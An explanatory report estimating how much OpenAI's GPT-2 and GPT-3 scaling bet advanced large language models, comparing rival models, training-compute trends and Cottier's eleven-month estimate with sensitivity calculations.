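# How much OpenAI's bet advanced the arrival of large language models

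## The question and how a head start can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, built two of the early ones. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It made each far larger than the model before, and paid for the extra size without knowing how much it would help. Google, DeepMind (a London laboratory under the same owner as Google) and several other companies later built comparable models. They might well have done so without OpenAI's bet, and the open question is how much longer it would have taken them.

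The answer affects how we should judge races between AI developers. If one company's decision brought the technology forward by years, one company's restraint might also delay a technology by years. But if rivals were close behind and would have built it anyway, a single developer gains the world little time by holding back. Nobody can rerun 2019 and 2020 without OpenAI, so any figure is an estimate based partly on recorded dates and partly on judgement about what people would have done.

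### What OpenAI built

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, write that probability as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token (a word or a piece of a word), and each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A neural network computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. To write text, the trained model repeatedly picks a likely next token and appends it.

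GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts other users approved of. The common practice then was fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a lot of text and training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Radford and colleagues skipped that step. They gave GPT-2 a passage and some questions about it, and its answers scored 55 out of 100 on a reading test called CoQA. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, even though GPT-2 hadn't been trained on any of the test's 127,000-odd training examples. The researchers had speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn tasks like translation and question answering from web text, because the text contains many examples of people doing them and learning the tasks would help the model predict it.

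OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up" of the company's first GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse, but conceded that some other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce it.

GPT-3 repeated the recipe with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept almost the same network design and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Their paper also shows how to work out the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For every token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as that. The total is six operations per parameter per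 token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten years to train GPT-3 and tens of days to train GPT-2.

GPT-3 drew attention for few-shot prompting. The user writes a handful of worked examples into the model's input, typically between 10 and 100 in these experiments, then adds a new case and lets the model continue, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The best fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up had scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples, compared with about 4% for GPT-2 and 36.6% for a fine-tuned competitor.

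The examples seem to have been useful because of the model's size. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions for comparison and tested them all on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Showing examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten percentage points but lowered the smallest version's by almost 20%.

### What could have come later

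The claim that large language models would have come later without OpenAI could be about a model of GPT-3's size, the discovery that such a model learns tasks from its prompt, or an assistant that the public can talk to. Each might have been delayed by a different amount of time.

Size is the easiest of these to define, though the number of parameters alone is a poor guide. Brown and colleagues point out that other researchers had already built models with 100 billion parameters using the mixture-of-experts method, in which the network uses only a small part of itself for each token. Such a model takes far less compute to train than a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token. This report therefore uses "GPT-3-scale model" to mean a dense language model trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP, the threshold Cottier (2022) uses in *Drivers of large language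 model diffusion*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities.

The discovery about prompts is harder to date, because GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI held a workshop on GPT-3, and two summaries of it differ slightly on this point. According to Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples was "mostly absent in GPT-2". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) credits GPT-2 with some ability to do tasks without examples, and GPT-3 with learning newer ones from examples. Both say participants were surprised that more size and more data had been enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, says most people, including its author, were surprised that so large an increase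 had not run into diminishing returns. Such widespread surprise suggests that few outsiders would have paid for the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about the handful of people who set budgets at Google and DeepMind.

OpenAI's accounts from 2020 differ on how far it had planned the discovery of few-shot learning. In a press statement for that year's NeurIPS conference, the company recalls setting out to build a model ten times larger than any before, from which few-shot learning then "emerged". The statement has the same title as the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In the paper, Brown and colleagues present the ability as the hypothesis they were testing. Prediction had been improving smoothly as models grew, so learning from the prompt might improve too.

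If few-shot learning was a by-product of size, any laboratory that built a model as large as GPT-3 for other reasons would probably have stumbled on it. But if people had to be looking for it, a laboratory that usually fine-tuned its models could have had a large enough one for some time without noticing that it could do this. Google trained T5 in 2019 with about a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and still fine-tuned it for its tasks.

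The public assistant came last, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* complains that the company followed it with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February and a plan for GPT-4 within months, before society had even partly adapted. To release a chatbot, a company needs both a capable model and someone willing to accept the risk of making it public. A rival could therefore have been far behind OpenAI on model size but close behind on chatbots, or the reverse.

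### Without what, exactly?

The head start is how much earlier a kind of model arrived than it would have without OpenAI's bet. This definition is only as clear as the imagined world without the bet, and people who argue about OpenAI's influence often imagine different worlds.

If nobody had founded OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-2 or GPT-3. There would also have been no first GPT in 2018, one of the models that made it normal to train a network on general text and then fine-tune it, and its absence might have slowed everyone. But the researchers would still have existed. Brown and colleagues list their contributions: Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up language models, Alec Radford first showed few-shot learning in them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Dario Amodei designed and led the research. If they had all worked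 at Google, they might have made the same case to an employer that could afford it. Cottier thinks OpenAI got there before Google mainly because it was more willing to use the compute needed.

People carried the idea between laboratories. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving for early discussions about scaling language models. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. A world in which the whole team scatters to other employers is a more extreme version of his move and probably gives the shortest head start.

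From here on, "without OpenAI's bet" means, more narrowly, that OpenAI exists and employs the same researchers, but they work on something else instead of scaling the first GPT up into GPT-2 and GPT-3. This baseline also removes the company's measurements of how prediction improves with size, since Kaplan and McCandlish used them to plan GPT-3. Rivals keep the staff, money and computers they really had, so their actual records remain usable as evidence. The baseline is somewhat artificial, though. People who believed in scale as firmly as Sutskever did would not have put off pursuing it for years, and if some of them had left to try it elsewhere, the wait for large language models would have been shorter than this baseline implies.

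An even smaller change would be to let OpenAI build GPT-3 but keep it secret. This change concerns only publication, because the model would still arrive when it did. Some of the available testimony is nevertheless about this case. When a researcher recalls how much GPT-3 sped up another laboratory, the implied comparison is with a world that still had GPT-2. Removing both models should slow the rivals at least as much, and perhaps much more.

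### From the observed lag to the head start

The observed lag is the time between OpenAI's model and a rival's comparable one in the actual world. It is tempting to treat this as the head start, since it comes straight from the calendar. But the rival had seen GPT-3, or heard about it, and may have hurried as a result. Call the time it saved in this way the example effect. For a single rival:

head start = observed lag + example effect

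Suppose a laboratory finishes its model 12 months after OpenAI, and would have needed 9 months longer had it never heard of GPT-3. Without OpenAI, such a model would have arrived 21 months later than it did. That is the head start, and the observed lag of 12 months understates it by almost half.

With several rivals, the world has to wait only for whichever would have finished first:

head start = the smallest value of (observed lag + example effect) among all rivals

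A second hypothetical laboratory finished 16 months after OpenAI, and OpenAI's example saved it only 2 months. Without that example, it would have finished 18 months after OpenAI. That is still sooner than the first laboratory would have finished without the example, so the head start is 18 months, even though the first laboratory actually finished earlier. The fastest follower may simply have been the one that GPT-3 influenced most.

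The size of the example effect should depend on what was holding a rival back. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes Cottier's research, identifies access to compute as the main obstacle to building such models, followed by engineering expertise. DeepMind and Google instead seemed to lack the insight that these models are useful and that the gains from size are predictable. News of GPT-3 could supply that insight overnight, but it could not supply chips, and OpenAI did not release its training software. The example effect should therefore be largest at a rich laboratory that doubted the value of large models, and small at one that was already convinced and waiting for hardware.

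OpenAI's bet may also have delayed other companies' models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, and a company that can rent a model has less reason to train one. Any firm that built its own model later because of GPT-3, or never built one, also belongs on the list of rivals. Start-ups later founded by GPT-3's makers do not belong on the list, because without the bet those founders would have had no GPT-3 experience.

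Uncertainty about when each rival would have built the model tends to shorten the expected wait, because only one of them has to succeed. If three laboratories each had an even chance of building it by some date, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be seven in eight. But independence is doubtful here. If DeepMind and Google both hesitated because neither believed that size alone would work, they could easily have gone on hesitating together, and adding rivals would then shorten the expected wait much less.

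### Dates and witnesses

These calculations all need dates, and each model has more than one. Its developer has it from the day training ends, but everyone else learns of it on publication, which can be much later. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper was published. He allows three months for testing and writing, and so estimates that OpenAI deliberately delayed publication by about four months.

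That is an outsider's guess, but an insider supports the general picture. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Cottier quotes one in which a senior member of OpenAI said, "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out." The same person described the strain of holding an unpublished result while somebody else might publish first, so at least one insider thought a rival could be near. It is less clear how much of the gap was deliberate, since Meta, the owner of Facebook, later trained its own copy of GPT-3 and took four months from the end of training to publish a paper.

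Mixing training dates with publication dates can greatly change the measured lag. Suppose one laboratory finishes training a model in January and publishes in July, and another finishes that December and publishes a year later. The second is 11 months behind by training dates and 17 by publication dates, but only 5 counting from the first laboratory's paper to the second's finished model. For the observed lag, it is better to compare the dates when training ended, where those are known.

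The example effect has a different starting date, since a rival can react only to what it has heard. Rivals usually learn of a model from the paper, but they may hear sooner through gossip or a new colleague, or pay real attention only later. Lynch dates GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper. Cottier found that excitement grew rapidly only once early users began posting on Twitter about what the model could do.

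The evidence for what a laboratory intended, as opposed to what it published, is mostly people's accounts, and the later ones need care. Now that everybody knows scale worked, people can easily remember being surer of it than they were. At the end of 2020 OpenAI itself told the press that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling". Loyalties have also shifted, as Amodei went on to found Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and Irving worked for both sides in this story. Such moves give a witness wider knowledge, but also new reasons to make one laboratory look bolder, or more careful, than another.

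A dispute about GPT-2 shows how much accounts can change over time. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that, six years after the event, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an expectation that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, replied that "none of it" had rested on that idea. The February 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since it gives fake news, impersonation and spam as the reasons for holding the model back and doesn't mention a sudden leap. Brundage co-wrote the announcement, so he isn't neutral, but it predates the dispute.

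## GPT-2 and the larger models built within a year of it

The baseline removes both GPT-2 and GPT-3, so part of the head start could come from GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and within a year NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft had each built a larger model. How much GPT-2 influenced them depends on what these companies already knew in 2018 and whose design they used.

### What Google had already published

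Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network that all these models use, in 2017. They built it for machine translation. Its main component, self-attention, replaces the network's representation of each token with a weighted average over the other tokens, using weights that the network computes. This lets two words that are far apart affect each other directly. The original transformer had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, used a single stack of layers that predicted the next token.

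Google's BERT came out later that year. It learned by filling in words that its makers blanked out of passages, so it could use the text on both sides of each gap. That made it good at classifying text and finding answers in it, but badly suited to writing. The larger version had about 0.33 billion parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

BERT did more than GPT-2 to make training on general text standard. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, October 2019) described the method as increasingly common and credited it with the best results on many of the field's main tests. Its five examples start with BERT and don't include GPT-2.

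These Google researchers also had their own reasons to expect bigger models to do better. They cite eight papers for that claim, including GPT-2 and six papers from 2016 to 2018. A list of citations compiled afterwards can make a field look more far-sighted than it was, but Google had clearly prepared for large models. In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, it published Mesh TensorFlow, software for training networks too big for one chip.

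### Three larger models

| Model | Made public | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | roughly 10²¹ | Predicts the next token |
| Megatron (NVIDIA) | By early September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | GPT-2's, enlarged |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | Encoder and decoder, then fine-tuning |
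| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | Predicts the next token, with Megatron's settings |

NVIDIA reported the compute for Megatron. The T5 and Turing-NLG figures are calculated with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Turing-NLG was trained on about 157 billion tokens. T5 was trained on about a trillion, but each token passes through only the encoder or the decoder, so the calculation counts only half the parameters.

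NVIDIA's Megatron is the clearest descendant of GPT-2. The researchers kept GPT-2's general design, made the network deeper and wider, and trained it on about 4.5 times as much text. Training took 9.2 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA makes the GPUs on which many laboratories train their models, and had an obvious interest in showing what they could do. On the project's web page, *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA names BERT and GPT-2 as the two recent papers that had demonstrated the benefits of large language models. Elsewhere it calls its own model "GPT-2 8B". An update on the web page is dated 5 September 2019, so the work was public before the paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019), appeared on 17 September.

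Without GPT-2, NVIDIA would probably still have built a large model to advertise its chips, and BERT was the obvious alternative. The March 2020 revision of *Megatron-LM* includes an enlarged BERT with 3.9 billion parameters, less than half the size of the paper's enlarged GPT-2. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

Raffel and colleagues built T5 with both an encoder and a decoder, like the original transformer, whereas GPT-2 had only a decoder. They hid 15% of the tokens in each passage, in runs averaging three tokens, and trained the network to write out the missing text. They then fine-tuned it on tasks rewritten so that both the input and the output were text. To get a translation, for example, they put "translate English to German:" in front of the sentence. T5 set new records on 18 of 24 tasks.

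Before building the largest version of its model, a Google team tested how best to use four times as much compute. The standard model scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Training it for four times as long raised the score to 74.7, and making it four times larger raised it to 78.0. The team then built a model with 11 billion parameters, about 50 times the size of the standard one, and judged the increase in size the most important ingredient in its best results. It had based the decision to scale up on its own measurements of the benefit of size, though these were limited.

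GPT-2 had some influence on T5. Raffel and colleagues list it among earlier attempts to put every language task into a single format, and among recent signs that scaling up worked better than careful engineering. They took their training text from a web crawl of April 2019, two months after OpenAI's announcement, so they could have enlarged their plans in response. But T5 used Google's own software and a training method closer to BERT's, and most of the evidence they cite for the benefits of scale is older than GPT-2.

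Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020 (BigDATAwire, *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model*, 2020). It followed GPT-2 indirectly, through NVIDIA's Megatron. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, the team used Megatron's training settings and the same type of data so that it could compare the two models. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to train larger models. They seemed to need fewer examples of each new task, so Microsoft thought it more efficient to train one big model centrally and share it than to train a new model for every task.

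That is close to the thinking behind GPT-3, but Microsoft hadn't found few-shot prompting. It called some of Turing-NLG's answers "zero shot", meaning that the model answered a question without being given a passage containing the answer. Microsoft still fine-tuned the model to summarize documents, using about four million examples.

T5 is the best guide to when a model of GPT-2's size would have arrived without GPT-2. Google published it eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. If GPT-2's example saved Google a few months, OpenAI advanced the arrival of a transformer with more than 1.5 billion parameters, trained on general text, by about a year. This estimate is a judgement and could easily be too high, since T5 was already seven times larger than GPT-2. Without GPT-2, a large model that predicts the next word might have taken longer to appear, because NVIDIA and Microsoft both based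 theirs on GPT-2's design.

### Fitting a model onto many chips

Models of GPT-3's size also needed new software. The V100, the GPU that NVIDIA and Microsoft used, had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. GPT-2's parameters take up only 3 gigabytes, but training needs much more than the parameters. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft, counted 16 bytes for each one:

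- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it
- 12 bytes for the optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, which keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages

Training GPT-2 takes 24 gigabytes of memory to hold the model, and temporary working space can push the total past the 32-gigabyte limit of a single GPU. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 gigabytes, or at least 50 of those GPUs, before counting working space.

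In data parallelism, the usual way of adding GPUs, every GPU keeps a complete copy of the model and works on different text, and the GPUs then average their gradients. This makes training faster, but the model still has to fit on one GPU.

NVIDIA's method, also called Megatron-LM, split each layer across several GPUs. A transformer layer consists mostly of multiplications by large tables of parameters. Megatron-LM gives each GPU some columns of one table and the matching rows of the next, so each GPU can do its share of both multiplications without data from the others. The GPUs then add up their results. They exchange data only twice per layer when the network processes text, and twice more when it computes the gradients. NVIDIA split its 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs and ran 64 such groups in parallel.

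NVIDIA published the Megatron-LM code. A graduate student at Brown University who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with that code and enough money. Rajbhandari and colleagues put the technique's practical limit at about 20 billion parameters, because GPUs exchange data far more slowly between servers than within one. When they used Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over several servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

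ZeRO removes the duplicate copies that data parallelism creates. In its first stage, each GPU keeps the optimiser's 12 bytes only for its own share of the parameters, updates that share, and passes the new values to the others. With N GPUs, the memory needed on each one falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 4 + 12/N. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, it falls from 120 gigabytes to 31. The later stages divide up the gradients and then the parameters themselves, which reduces this to about 2 gigabytes. ZeRO also works with Megatron-LM.

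Microsoft's stated limits rose quickly:

- **October 2019:** Rajbhandari and colleagues ran models of 80 billion parameters efficiently and fitted one of 100 billion into memory. They thought that an existing system of 1,024 GPUs might train models of this size "in a few weeks".
- **February 2020:** Microsoft released the first stage of ZeRO to the public in a software package called DeepSpeed. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* gives its limit as 100 billion parameters, with support for 200 billion and eventually trillions planned.
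- **May 2020:** Microsoft's *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* reports running 170 billion parameters on 400 GPUs, and expects 1,000 GPUs to allow about 200 billion. The announcement still calls Turing-NLG the largest publicly known language model, so it must predate the GPT-3 paper of the same month.

These were tests of speed and memory, and Microsoft did not train the largest models to completion. The estimate of a few weeks also assumed that a 100-billion-parameter model would need no more text than BERT and would use the hardware about as efficiently. The second assumption looks optimistic, since Microsoft later found its May version up to five times faster than its first. Still, the approach worked, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes how the two companies later combined their tools to train a model three times the size of GPT-3.

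### How near was 100 billion parameters?

On one reading of this record, OpenAI was only slightly ahead of a fast-moving field. The largest published model of this kind grew elevenfold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. Another year at that pace would have produced one with about 190 billion parameters by February 2021, nine months after the GPT-3 paper. The software to run a model that size existed before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and Microsoft already had a business reason to want such a model.

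But spending did not rise with parameter counts. Turing-NLG had about 50% more parameters than T5 but took only about half the compute to train. Better software let Microsoft train it on 256 GPUs, where Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024. Microsoft believed its software could handle a model with 100 billion parameters, but the model it trained had 17 billion.

Training GPT-3 took about ten times as much compute as T5 and 20 times as much as Turing-NLG. NVIDIA's cluster of 512 GPUs and Microsoft's test cluster of 400 each sustained roughly 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken about eight months on either cluster, compared with nine days for Megatron. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had not announced plans to use that much compute on a model, although Google's small chatbot Meena had used about a third as much as GPT-3 by January 2020.

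Microsoft is also a poor example of a rival moving independently. It supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so some of its engineers may have known that a model of about 175 billion parameters was coming when they tested one of 170 billion. Its own model also descended from GPT-2. Without OpenAI's bet, Microsoft would have had less reason to develop this software so quickly, and models might have taken more than a year to grow elevenfold.

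The second reading therefore seems more accurate about money, though the first is right about the engineering. By May 2020, a company with 1,024 V100s could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in about three months at the speeds Microsoft reported, plus any time lost to failed runs. Without OpenAI, most of the delay would have been spent waiting for someone to decide that the result was worth tying up that many GPUs.

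## GPT-3 against the trend in training compute

If a model like GPT-3 mostly required someone to decide to use that much compute, the earlier trend in training compute gives some idea of how long the wait would otherwise have been. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, found in May 2024 that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. That growth would eventually have brought a language model to GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP even without OpenAI. The later that would have happened after May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out, the more unusual OpenAI's bet was.

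### An estimate of eleven months

Cottier tried to work out when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, going by what they knew just before it became public. His answer was April 2021, 11 months after the actual paper, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. It is a weighted average of three guesses:

| Basis | Expected date | 90% interval | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
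| Average compute trend | June 2022 | August 2021 to April 2023 | 25 | 30% |
| Trend adjusted for the most expensive models | July 2020 | December 2019 to May 2021 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | July 2020 to March 2022 | 12 | 20% |

The sum, in months, is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.5 + 1 + 2.4 = 10.9

For the average trend, Cottier combined several trend lines from Epoch AI's data and found when they reached GPT-3's compute. This method gives too late a date because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models, which reach any given level of compute well before typical ones do. Cottier included trend lines for large-scale systems to correct for this, but thought the resulting date was probably still too late.

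For the adjusted trend, he looked only at language models and judged by eye how far those trained with the most compute were above the trend line. Models with about ten times the trend's compute were common. On that basis, a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be unremarkable once the line reached 3 × 10²², which happened in late July 2020. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know.

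The expected date depends heavily on the tenfold allowance. Cottier's readings imply that the line was rising about threefold every six months, so a threefold allowance would move the date to early 2021, and no allowance would move it to about August 2021. Three earlier Google models were more than ten times above the line. The chatbot Meena was about 11 times above it in January 2020, a 2014 translation model about 18 times, and a 2016 translation system about 345 times, though Cottier excluded that one as too extreme. If leaps like the one in 2016 count as normal, GPT-3 wasn't early. Because all three outliers came from Google, a sudden jump by Google in 2020 or 2021 would have had precedents.

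The remaining guess comes from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier", but that it was hard to know for sure. The researcher added that other groups were training bigger models every few months, though not everyone could see that scale mattered most. Cottier calls this an off-hand comment and admits that it isn't directly about when people expected GPT-3. It is an estimate of the example effect, which Cottier puts at six months for Google and DeepMind.

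### How firm is the figure?

The answer depends mainly on how the weights are split between the two trends.

| Average trend | Adjusted trend | Researcher | Result in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.9 (Cottier's choice) |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 15.5 |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 10.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 29% | 4.9 |

Leaving out the researcher's estimate of 12 months hardly changes the result, because it is close to the average. Every ten percentage points of weight moved from the adjusted trend to the average trend add 2.3 months. There is a good case for giving the average trend less weight than Cottier did, since it describes the wrong kind of model, and that would lower the estimate to around six months.

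The interval is shakier than the central figure. Each guess has a margin of roughly ten months either way. Errors partly cancel when someone averages independent guesses, and with these weights the margin shrinks to about six months:

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6.2

That reproduces Cottier's 5 to 17 months. (He gives the later end as October 2022, but 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021.) But as he warns, the two trend estimates use the same data, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other, and the interval should probably be wider. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the margin would be about eight months and the interval 3 to 19 months.

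Even this understates how much the guesses differ. Cottier's interval contains only one of the three central values, the researcher's 12 months. Averaging makes sense if all three are estimates of the same thing, each with some error. If the weights are instead the chances that each method is right, the average is still 11 months, but with bell-shaped errors the 90% interval runs from about 6 months before the actual GPT-3 paper to 31 months after it.

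The expected date may also differ from the date on which a model would have arrived. Cottier notes that somebody could have published an equivalent model sooner than experts expected. But the trend includes GPT-2 and the models that copied its design, and without OpenAI's bet those models would be missing or later, so the trend would be lower. Without the four-month delay that Cottier suspects, GPT-3 would have been about 15 months ahead of the same trend.

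### Closing the gap from Meena

A simpler calculation starts from the largest language model before GPT-3. In its table of training compute, Epoch AI puts Meena at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, published on 28 January 2020, and GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³, published exactly four months later. If compute grows by a factor r each year, then after t years it has grown by rᵗ. Setting that equal to the gap k between the two models and solving for t gives:

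t = ln k / ln r

Here k is 3.1 / 1.1, or about 2.8. At 4.5-fold growth a year, t is 0.69 years, or about eight months. On that trend from Meena, a model with GPT-3's compute would have appeared around the start of October 2020, only four months after GPT-3 did.

This date shifts by several months depending on the growth rate used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a current rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold; fourfold growth gives nine months and sixfold gives seven. For AI models in general since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (September 2025) gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year, with most of the growth coming from higher spending.

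Growth since 2020 is an awkward guide to a world without GPT-3, because GPT-3 may have caused some of it. In its May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI also calculated rates using only models released before June 2020, and these differ widely:

| Models covered | Growth per year | Time to close the gap | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2-fold | 10.7 months | December 2020 |
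| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 7.7 months | September 2020 |
| Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 6.4 months | August 2020 |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 5.5 months | July 2020 |

"Frontier" in the third row means among the ten largest models at the time of release. On these figures, GPT-3 was about two to seven months early, less than Cottier's central estimate. Much of the difference comes from using Meena as the starting point. Meena was already far above the trend line, so the calculation assumes that somebody had already made most of the leap.

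Meena's compute is uncertain too. Google trained it for 30 days on 1,024 TPUs, the company's own AI chips, but the total depends on how close the chips came to their peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak. At 30%, Meena used about 10²³ FLOP, and fivefold annual growth would take nearly nine months to close the gap with GPT-3. At 50%, it used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and closing the gap would take less than five months. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, which is slightly more than the gap between Meena and GPT-3.

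A more serious problem is that no single company's compute grows smoothly. Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Between that system and Meena, Google's compute grew 2.3-fold a year, a rate that would close the gap between Meena and GPT-3 in 15 months. But BERT, in October 2018, used only 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Measured from BERT to Meena, the growth was about a hundredfold a year, which would close the same gap in under three months.

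In Epoch AI's table, no Google model published in the 15 months after Meena used more compute than Meena. The closest were two language models at 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, published in October 2020 and January 2021. At fivefold growth a year, Google should have reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of that period. The table also contains no other language model with GPT-3's compute published by April 2021, the date implied by Cottier's average, although every laboratory had known about GPT-3 for 11 months by then. The table is incomplete and goes by publication dates, but it suggests that the smooth trend gives too early a date for the next published model of this size.

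### Why equal compute doesn't mean an equal model

Google published Meena before GPT-3, and its training compute exceeds the threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a GPT-3-scale model. Cottier leaves it off his list of GPT-3-like models because his full definition also requires enough training text for the size of the network, roughly in line with published scaling laws. He added this requirement because he considers the compute threshold a flawed proxy, since a developer can waste any amount of compute.

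Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, two very different models can take the same amount of compute to train. The rule counts a token every time the network trains on it. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer could train a network of GPT-3's size on 95 billion tokens, or one of GPT-2's size on 11 trillion. The second option needs 37 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3. A developer without that much text has to train on the same text repeatedly, and the network learns less from it each time.

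Training a small chatbot like Meena for three times as long would have matched GPT-3's compute without producing anything like GPT-3. To get a comparable model, Google had to train a far larger network on general text. The gap-closing formula estimates when someone might have been ready to spend enough, but not what kind of model they would have spent it on.

Compute is still a useful measure, because Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to scale. That leaves about a third for better methods, and a rival starting later would have had more of those available.

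### What DeepMind had already spent on games

Alphabet owns both Google and DeepMind, and DeepMind had used comparable compute on computer games before GPT-3. Epoch AI's table lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, with a publication date of October 2019. AlphaStar's compute is the same as Meena's and about a third of GPT-3's. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

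The AlphaStar figure is approximate because it is unclear whether a "TPU" means a single chip or a board of four. DeepMind trained 12 versions of the program for 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each. Assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the total is about 5 × 10²² FLOP if a TPU is one chip and about 2 × 10²³ if it is a board. AlphaStar therefore took roughly between a sixth and two-thirds of GPT-3's compute.

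DeepMind may have reached this scale two years earlier, but published estimates conflict. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024), all of Epoch AI, named two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later table puts them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times below that threshold.

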